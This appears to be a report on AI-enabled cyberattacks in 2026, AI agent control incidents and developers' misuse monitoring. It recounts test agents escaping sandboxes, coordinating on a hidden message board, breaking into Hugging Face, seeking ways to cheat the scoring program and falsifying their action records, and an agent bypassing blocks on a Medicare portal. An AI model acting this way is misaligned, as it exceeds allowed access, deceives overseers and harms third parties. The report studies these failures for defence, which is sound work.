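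Several attackers stole the keys that customers use to connect to an AI service, and the activist used only stolen keys for a month. The customers paid for the attacks and appeared to be responsible for them, which makes it harder for the AI company to monitor misuse. The Russian-speaking criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked.

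Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable lines of models. The attackers had used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company credits safeguards that greatly reduce how much Fable and Mythos will help with an attack. Restricted access to Mythos probably helped too, and the finding also depends on Anthropic's ability to notice misuse. Even so, it suggests that the recorded attacks used weaker models than those with the best test results, and so are a poor guide to what attackers could do with the strongest models.

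### What national agencies have reported

The UK's NCSC had forecast that by 2027 most groups of attackers would almost certainly be using or repurposing commercial and open-source AI models, which is roughly what happened. But for much of 2026, the expected wave of attacks did not appear. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been publishing fixes at record rates since June, but that by 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

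On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, but that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to the spread of ready-made hacking frameworks, which connect a model to attack tools and let it work through an intrusion step by step. Their makers intended them for security tests, but attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

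The two November statements can both be true, because attacks can increase without a rise in the exploitation of newly discovered flaws. Defenders and researchers using AI to search code found most of the thousands of newly fixed flaws, and attackers do not need any of them. The NCSC found that the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. There may also have been a delay, because victims had to investigate and report their incidents before the NCSC could see a pattern going back to September.

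US agencies gave a similar account in December. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had hit. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued comparable alerts. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) summarises these alerts as describing familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

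On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, around the world since at least October. It added that various attackers had used one framework since at least August against industries including finance, healthcare and semiconductors. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the targeted agencies or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. According to Martin, attackers also reportedly used a framework to break into the European Commission in October.

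These warnings are credible because the agencies deal with victims directly and do not depend on what AI companies choose to publish. The agreement among the agencies is weaker evidence than it seems, because allied agencies share information and may be describing some of the same incidents. The warnings' main weakness is that they lack numbers, so nobody outside the NCSC can tell whether "a marked rise" means 20 more incidents or 2,000.

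The warnings may also increase the number of AI-assisted attacks recorded. Victims usually struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI, but the NCSC says that today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Once an agency has told organisations what to look for, more of them will recognise AI-assisted attacks that they would previously have recorded as ordinary hacking. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out attackers whose use of AI goes unnoticed.

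The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which found that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This made software flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords. AI could have contributed to the increase, but the figure doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't. The share could also have risen because another way of breaking in became less common.

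### Speed, scale and skill

The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest for speed. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. The NCSC and CISA both say that attackers work faster with AI frameworks than without them. None of these sources measures how much faster, which would require a comparison with similar attacks carried out without AI. Criminals also moved quickly before AI, so the fastest cases in a selected set may make the difference look larger than it is.

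According to the NCSC, attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency says organisations can use standard good practice to prevent nearly everything it has seen.

There is good evidence that attackers using AI try more targets, but less evidence that they succeed more often. CISA says the frameworks increase both the number of organisations attackers target and the variety of routes they try. The Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one approach with small changes. Anthropic's explanation is that each attempt takes less effort with AI while the possible reward stays about the same, so more victims become worth attacking. Success rates vary widely, from a handful of about 30 targets in the 2025 campaign to at least 14 of the activist's 42 targets.

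The timing of the rise also fits the spread of open-weight models, since one comparable to Mythos Preview was expected at around the same time. But the NCSC's description suggests that price and convenience mattered more than stronger models, because the attacks it saw needed no unusual ability. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described the same conditions in July: open-weight models were improving, underground markets were selling AI hacking services, and criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of trying to automate whole attacks.

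More AI autonomy does not necessarily mean more damage. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want.

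The claims about how much skill attackers need are the most disputed. Anthropic's September report argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Security researcher Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb a code of ethics along the way. If AI gives the same ability to people without that training, fewer of those who have it will hold back.

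Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of banned accounts, offers some evidence that AI helps less skilled attackers. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a smaller gap than one would expect if AI made no difference. Help Net Security's article on the same data makes a stronger claim in its headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. But the study recorded what people used Claude for and did not test whether their attacks worked, so a beginner who asked for help with 16 techniques may have failed at most of them.

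The attackers in the individual cases were not clearly beginners either. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the Chinese-speaking group as two undergraduates who ran an automated operation to produce exploits, but Anthropic's own account mentions several operators, two of them computing students. One student had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian-speaking espionage group also had well-developed tools and methods.

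These cases better support the claim that AI lets capable people do the work of a larger team than the claim that it turns beginners into capable attackers. The activist's case comes closest to supporting the second claim, because one person attacked 42 organisations and built a large search service from the results. Anthropic says such a campaign would have needed a team a year earlier, but it says little about how skilled the activist already was.

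## Break-ins that AI agents carried out without being told to

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on tasks that did not involve attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the break-in a week after Hugging Face did, even though its staff had seen related behaviour in late May and late June.

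### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. Some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial models, and no second model reviewed risky actions before the agents took them.

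That left isolation as the main safeguard. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install programs, so the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

### Warnings from May to early July

Agents had started misusing the package service during training in the spring. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

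On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet. The same day, agents found six login keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet. This was arguably already a control incident, but agents kept using the message board through June.

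The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but responders did not discover this until 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed it.

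This time OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the message board or why it mattered. The company had repaired the flaw, but the agents in the resumed tests had been learning to use such message boards in training.

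### What the agents reached

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. They did this, and later broke into Hugging Face, by exploiting previously unknown flaws and using login details that people had left exposed online.

That evening an agent with an apparently impossible task started a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

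On Saturday 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several of the company's clusters, which are groups of servers that work together. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets, copied four private code repositories, and collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. One agent edited some private source code and proposed the change, but nobody accepted it.

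The incident also affected outside organisations other than Hugging Face. Agents stored stolen material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and they took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. The Decoder reports that the incident compromised login details on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. He concluded that the agents had been mapping out what they could do rather than trying to break things.

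### How OpenAI learned of its own part

A language model that Hugging Face used to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. The company had already worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but did not know which model the agents ran on. It considered either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model. Both possibilities involved a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigation took longer to start because commercial models refused to analyse the attack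 records, which contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

While OpenAI's ExploitGym tests were still running, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

An alert on 19 July about a different break-in led OpenAI to the answer. Agents running another unreleased model had found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and were using them to take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

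On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among the files that agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package service in its records. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realised during this exchange that the two companies were investigating the same event. That day, the public still knew only what Hugging Face had announced, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described an attack by an unidentified "AI agent framework". OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July.

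OpenAI told the victim and the public quickly once it understood what had happened. Nearly all the delay came earlier, when its staff saw parts of the behaviour but did not treat them as an emergency. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But people had already seen agents on the message board in May and June, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

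The full account took longer to appear. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made a similar request the next day, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By 29 July Hugging Face had published its own detailed technical account. OpenAI gave its first full timeline at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published its technical report later.

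### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's explanation begins with the test, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's attempts. Some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the board.

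Training had also rewarded this kind of probing. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common as training went on. Agents looked for another way to succeed because their tasks were impossible, and training helps explain why they went outside their limits to find one.

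OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues report that agents attacked it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their account, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it within hours of starting the message board. They did not submit these answers, because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to disguise the cheating. OpenAI's scoring program did not check that record, so the answers would have earned full marks.

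The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, and in it they often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One agent noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered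 alerting a human to what others were doing, and none that tried.

As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of those on the board had got there by looking for a way to cheat. The 90% rate is therefore for agents that were already breaking the rules together, and is weak evidence of how often an agent would start an attack by itself.

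The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scoring program. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people, though they could not rule out having missed cleverer falsification.

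OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and looked at events from 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine the behaviour in May, how it arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they marked in the text.

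Many transcripts were also too long for a person to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, and the investigators acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis. They caught several ordinary mistakes in its work. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain than their message counts, because a count is easier to check than a summary of what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve.

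### Other control incidents

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of several control incidents in 2026. The table lists the dates for each incident, with a dash where the cited accounts give none.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer detected it | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model submitted 20 unfinished visa forms to the US State Department | May and August | — | — | October, by Anthropic |
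| OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | — | About 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after detecting the break-in itself | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October |
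| Google's Gemini models entered three companies | — | — | — | Summer |
| Claude models entered three companies | — | — | — | Summer |

An OpenAI agent asked to research what Australia spends on public healthcare went to a government site that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page says that the agent bypassed repeated blocks and entered non-public areas. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

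OpenAI and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave different accounts of what else the agent did. OpenAI said it reached combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the two accounts. The difference matters because an agent that writes files can change or damage a system as well as expose information. Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

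Albanese was also angry about the delay, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, describes officials as furious. The agent entered the portal more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, yet the public learned of it two months later. Without the date OpenAI detected the event, it is impossible to tell how much of the 84 days the company spent unaware of it and how much it spent deciding what to say. The government then took about two weeks to tell the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays and worries in Canberra as well, based on emails and texts.

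In the two cases with full dates, the developer told the victim within about two weeks of detecting the incident. Detection took about a week in the Hugging Face case and roughly two months in the false police tip case. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies may be more willing to publish dates when they acted quickly. The table also omits any incident that nobody detected or announced.

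Hugging Face was also the only victim known to have discovered its incident without the developer's help. It is a technology company with its own security staff and an AI system monitoring its alerts. The visa forms and the police tip arrived through channels meant for messages from the public, so there was no intrusion for a security team to find.

### Misaligned agents or badly built tests

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions, but says this took a rare combination of circumstances. It also treats the incident as a warning that other organisations should expect human attackers to use groups of agents in the same way.

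Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, published by the legal and security publication Lawfare, blames the failures on the test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented these failures, and that the models did not outsmart the people in charge of them. He adds that making the world safer does not depend on whether the newest models are as powerful as their developers say.

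Much of OpenAI's own report supports Thallam. The company gave agents with hacking skills and no filters a route to a service shared by many other agents, and many test runs used the same login details for it. It set them tasks that may have been impossible. It let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the service. On 19 July, agents escaped one container by adapting an exploit for a flaw that was already public. Since the incident, OpenAI has removed the package service from that research environment and added a second, independent layer of isolation around risky tests. Security teams have long recommended this kind of separation, and OpenAI says security fundamentals remain as important as ever.

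Thallam's claim that nobody was outsmarted is harder to accept. OpenAI closed the first route on 5 and 6 July, and within two days agents found another by exploiting zero-days. Updates could not have prevented that, although stricter separation could have made the flaws useless. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached "Critical" hacking ability, the label OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra.

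The state of the test environment also explains only how the agents could attack, not why they did. They were instructed to use one particular vulnerability, and their reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds and carried on. A better sandbox would have contained those agents without changing what they tried to do. Off-limits probing also rose during training, which suggests that the model would have carried the habit into other settings.

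The smaller incidents help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that needs the internet for its work cannot be isolated from it. The Medicare agent had a harmless research task and, by the Australian account, kept going after the site had blocked it several times. That is better evidence of a problem with the model's behaviour than anything that happened in a hacking test, though the public record of the case is limited and partly disputed. The visa case fits both explanations. The practice form's failure to load was a fault in the test, but a careful person would not have submitted the real form instead.

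OpenAI's follow-up experiments can also support either side. The company reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on conditions a developer controls, as Thallam would expect. It also means that the models did not reliably stay within limits without those instructions and software. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and reports the result as a ratio, so it is unclear how often a customer's agent would still exceed its limits. With millions of agents in use, even a very low rate could produce many incidents.

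## How companies monitor the use of their models

Developers look for rare misbehaviour both in the requests of millions of customers and among the agents they run themselves. Misuse by customers is hard to detect because nearly everyone who asks about hacking has an innocent reason, and the few attackers often ask for the same things. Agents under test are easier to monitor in some respects because the developer controls their environment and can stop a test without interrupting any customer.

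### From sign-up to a ban

Monitoring begins with the customer's identity. An ordinary account usually needs little more than an email address and a way to pay, while access to riskier abilities may require a passport and a live photograph. These checks help a company connect accounts that belong to the same person and keep out people it has banned. OpenAI, for example, introduced a rule that one government ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Identity checks don't show what a customer intends to do.

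Once the customer starts using the model, one classifier can check each request before the model answers, and another can check the answer as the model writes it. Checking both is useful because the answer can be dangerous even when the request is vague, or harmless even when the request is alarming. For an agent, classifiers also check the commands it runs and the results it gets back, so one job may involve thousands of checks.

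Anthropic divides the cyber activity its classifiers look for into two categories, according to Cycode, a security company with verified access to Claude. The first includes ransomware and mass data theft, which have almost no defensive use, so Anthropic blocks help with them for everyone. The second includes exploiting vulnerabilities, which has both good and bad uses. The dental practice's IT contractor might exploit a vulnerability to confirm that a repair works, and an attacker might do it to get in. Anthropic blocks this by default but can lift the block for customers it has verified.

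When a classifier flags a request, OpenAI may block it, slow it down or send it to a different model. OpenAI distinguishes these measures from a refusal, in which the model itself declines to help. A separate classifier adds protection because it can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give.

Developers can also use detectors that read a model's internal activity. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before choosing each next word. Researchers can record these numbers while the model handles known attacks and known harmless work, then train a small program, often called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the numbers. But it learns from labelled examples, so it can mistake legitimate security work for an attack. Only whoever runs the model can use a probe,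 since customers normally receive just the text.

Many requests are hard to judge without looking at the account's other activity. Scanning a network, writing a login script and sorting a customer database are each normal tasks, but an account that does all three within an hour against the same company, with which it has no apparent connection, is much more suspicious. Account-level signals include the speed and timing of requests, the targets they mention, earlier alarms, and whether the work is moving through the stages of an intrusion. Several accounts may also share a target or a payment method.

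Human investigators then read the flagged conversations and try to find out whether the customer has permission to test the target. They also look for other accounts in the same operation and for possible victims. Anthropic relies heavily on this step. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's verified-access programme is closed to most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers several companies' models, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags.

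If the investigators confirm an attack, the company can ban every account involved. A ban may protect future targets, but it does not help an organisation whose data the attacker already has, so the company also needs to warn victims. Timing the bans is also difficult, because closing the first account immediately stops some of the harm but may limit what investigators learn about the other accounts and victims.

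### The records that monitoring needs

The table shows the data each step uses and how long the step needs it. Companies may keep the data for longer or shorter periods, depending on the product and the customer's contract.

| Step | Data | How long the step needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Name, ID document or business registration, payment details | While the account exists, and afterwards to recognise a banned customer |
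| Classifier | The request, the answer and the recent conversation | Seconds, unless it raises an alarm |
| Internal-activity detector | The model's internal numbers | Seconds, although the company can store the resulting score |
| Account-level signals | Times, volumes, targets and earlier alarms | Weeks or months |
| Human investigation | Full conversations and the agent's commands | Until the investigation ends |
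| Ban and warning | Linked accounts and the victims' details | Until the victims know, and longer for the ban itself |

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Classifiers can still work for these customers because they judge each exchange as it happens. But someone investigating misuse a week later has much less to read, and may not be able to tell which organisations the customer attacked.

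Anthropic's verified-access programme requires data retention so that the company can watch for misuse. In the spring of 2026, customers with zero data retention could not join at all, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form. The programme now makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption for the company's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic is also preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control. The public description of the verified-access programme does not give a retention period.

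Recent control incidents suggest that companies need to keep records for longer than 30 days. In both the Philadelphia police case and the Hugging Face break-in, the events began roughly two months or more before the developer understood what had happened. If either company had deleted its records after 30 days, its investigators would have lost much of the evidence. However, longer storage reduces customers' privacy and gives intruders more data to steal.

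### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. If its filter flags 95% of the attackers' accounts and 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 95 attackers' accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

The filter flags 95 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 innocent accounts, which is about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,095 flagged accounts belong to attackers. If the company banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban about 105 innocent customers for each attacker. If a human investigator spent 20 minutes on each flagged account instead, reviewing them all would take about 84 weeks of full-time work.

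Now suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged accounts, perhaps using their activity over the past month. This check keeps 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent accounts, which leaves about 86 attackers and 100 innocent customers. About 46% of the remaining flags are correct, and an investigator could review them all in less than two weeks. That is still far too many mistakes for automatic bans, so a person needs to make the final decision. The second check also drops nine or ten attackers, in addition to the five the filter missed, so about 14 of the original 100 escape.

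The second check works this well only if its mistakes differ from the filter's. Many of the innocent accounts that a cyber filter flags belong to professional security testers, whose activity may look suspicious to the second check too. If the second check left 10% of the innocent accounts flagged instead of 1%, about 1,000 of them would remain and only 8% of the flags would be correct. A second check is most useful when it draws on different information, such as proof of who the customer is or permission from the owner of the system under test.

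A company should not judge an account by a single request. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, at random. A software engineer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, but would be flagged only about once on average. If an attacker sent the same number and the filter flagged one in five, that would be 200 flags. A single flag looks the same for both, but the company can easily tell them apart by looking at each account's full history.

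A developer's test results can make a filter look more reliable than it would be in use. If a developer tested the invented filter on 1,000 malicious accounts and 1,000 innocent ones, it would flag 950 of the malicious accounts and one innocent one, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. In the earlier example of 10 million customers, less than 1% of the same filter's flags were correct. To predict how a safeguard will perform in use, an outsider needs its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common attackers are.

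Some results that developers and researchers published in 2026 leave out at least one of these. GPT-5.5 produced no exploits on ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters on. This is good evidence that the filters stop open requests for exploits, which are probably the easiest to recognise, but it doesn't show how often they stop legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges false positives in its description of verified access but doesn't give a rate.

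Methods for measuring how well these monitoring systems work are also new. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after its release, Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even shared terms as "nascent". In November 2026, NIST still listed monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work. Outsiders cannot compare how well companies' safeguards work until developers measure detection and false alarms in the same way.

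### Verified access

Verified access gives vetted security workers abilities that a company blocks for others, and it also makes monitoring easier. In the invented example, suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged accounts belonged to security workers and the company moved them into a separate programme. The share of the remaining flagged accounts that were correctly flagged would rise from under 1% to about 4.5% with the same filter.

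Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three.

| Tier | Who can qualify | What it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers | Incident response, analysis of malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | No default limit for organisations |
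| Red Team Access | Companies and in-house teams whose main work is authorised attacks | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools and exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids or transfers between banks | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's general models will review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts for customers outside the programme. At every tier, the company prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It may still block approved users' requests by mistake.

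Anthropic asks applicants for more evidence when the access they want carries more risk. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must provide its legal name, address and registration number. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must also prove that its employer has a serious security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and that the team has relevant qualifications or past work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews.

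Some organisations that do real security work may still not qualify. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether an applicant might pass the model's abilities on to others or could be compelled to provide access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These judgements go beyond checking identity, because a company can prove who it is and still work for someone who would misuse the model.

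Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use its access for clients needs separate permission for each service. If it gets permission for a managed service, its own staff must operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Without this rule, unvetted customers could get the same abilities through an approved company.

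A stolen account could defeat all of these checks, and several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report had used stolen keys to reach AI services. The programme therefore requires Defense Access members to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

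OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now offers under the name Daybreak. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added higher tiers in April for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use, risk, and how much they could strengthen security for others, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

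Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Only Red members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI is working to extend this to Blue. Organisations with Red approval can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. They need further approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, and can connect to it only from network addresses on an agreed list.

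Individual members need a paid plan, verified identity and a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. It gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for the new sign-in rules, while OpenAI's help page gives 1 October. Members who do not comply return to ordinary access and can still use ChatGPT.

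Identity checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to apply again. Even when the process works, a verified person can misuse a model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and are meant to add to its other safeguards. They can deter people who do not want their names attached to an attack, and they give investigators a name if an attack happens.

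Each company decides for itself who counts as a defender, so a security team that uses both companies' models has to satisfy two sets of rules. In March 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed a standard framework for defenders' access in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a response to a request from the US government. A common standard could save applicants time and make refusals easier to challenge. It could also let someone who fooled one company's checks use the same approval everywhere, unless each company kept monitoring how people used its models.

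### Restricted release

A developer can also keep an entire model from the public and give it only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. In June it extended the programme to 150 more organisations. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*, the company's reasons were that models with similar abilities could become more common within six to twelve months and that the industry had not yet found robust safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said it wanted to make such abilities generally available once stronger protections existed.

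A company can rely much less on classifiers when it restricts a model's release than when it makes the model generally available. If only a few hundred known organisations use the model, staff can learn what each one normally does with it, and a banned organisation faces real consequences. Restricting access also limits the model's benefit, because flaws in software that none of these organisations use may go unexamined.

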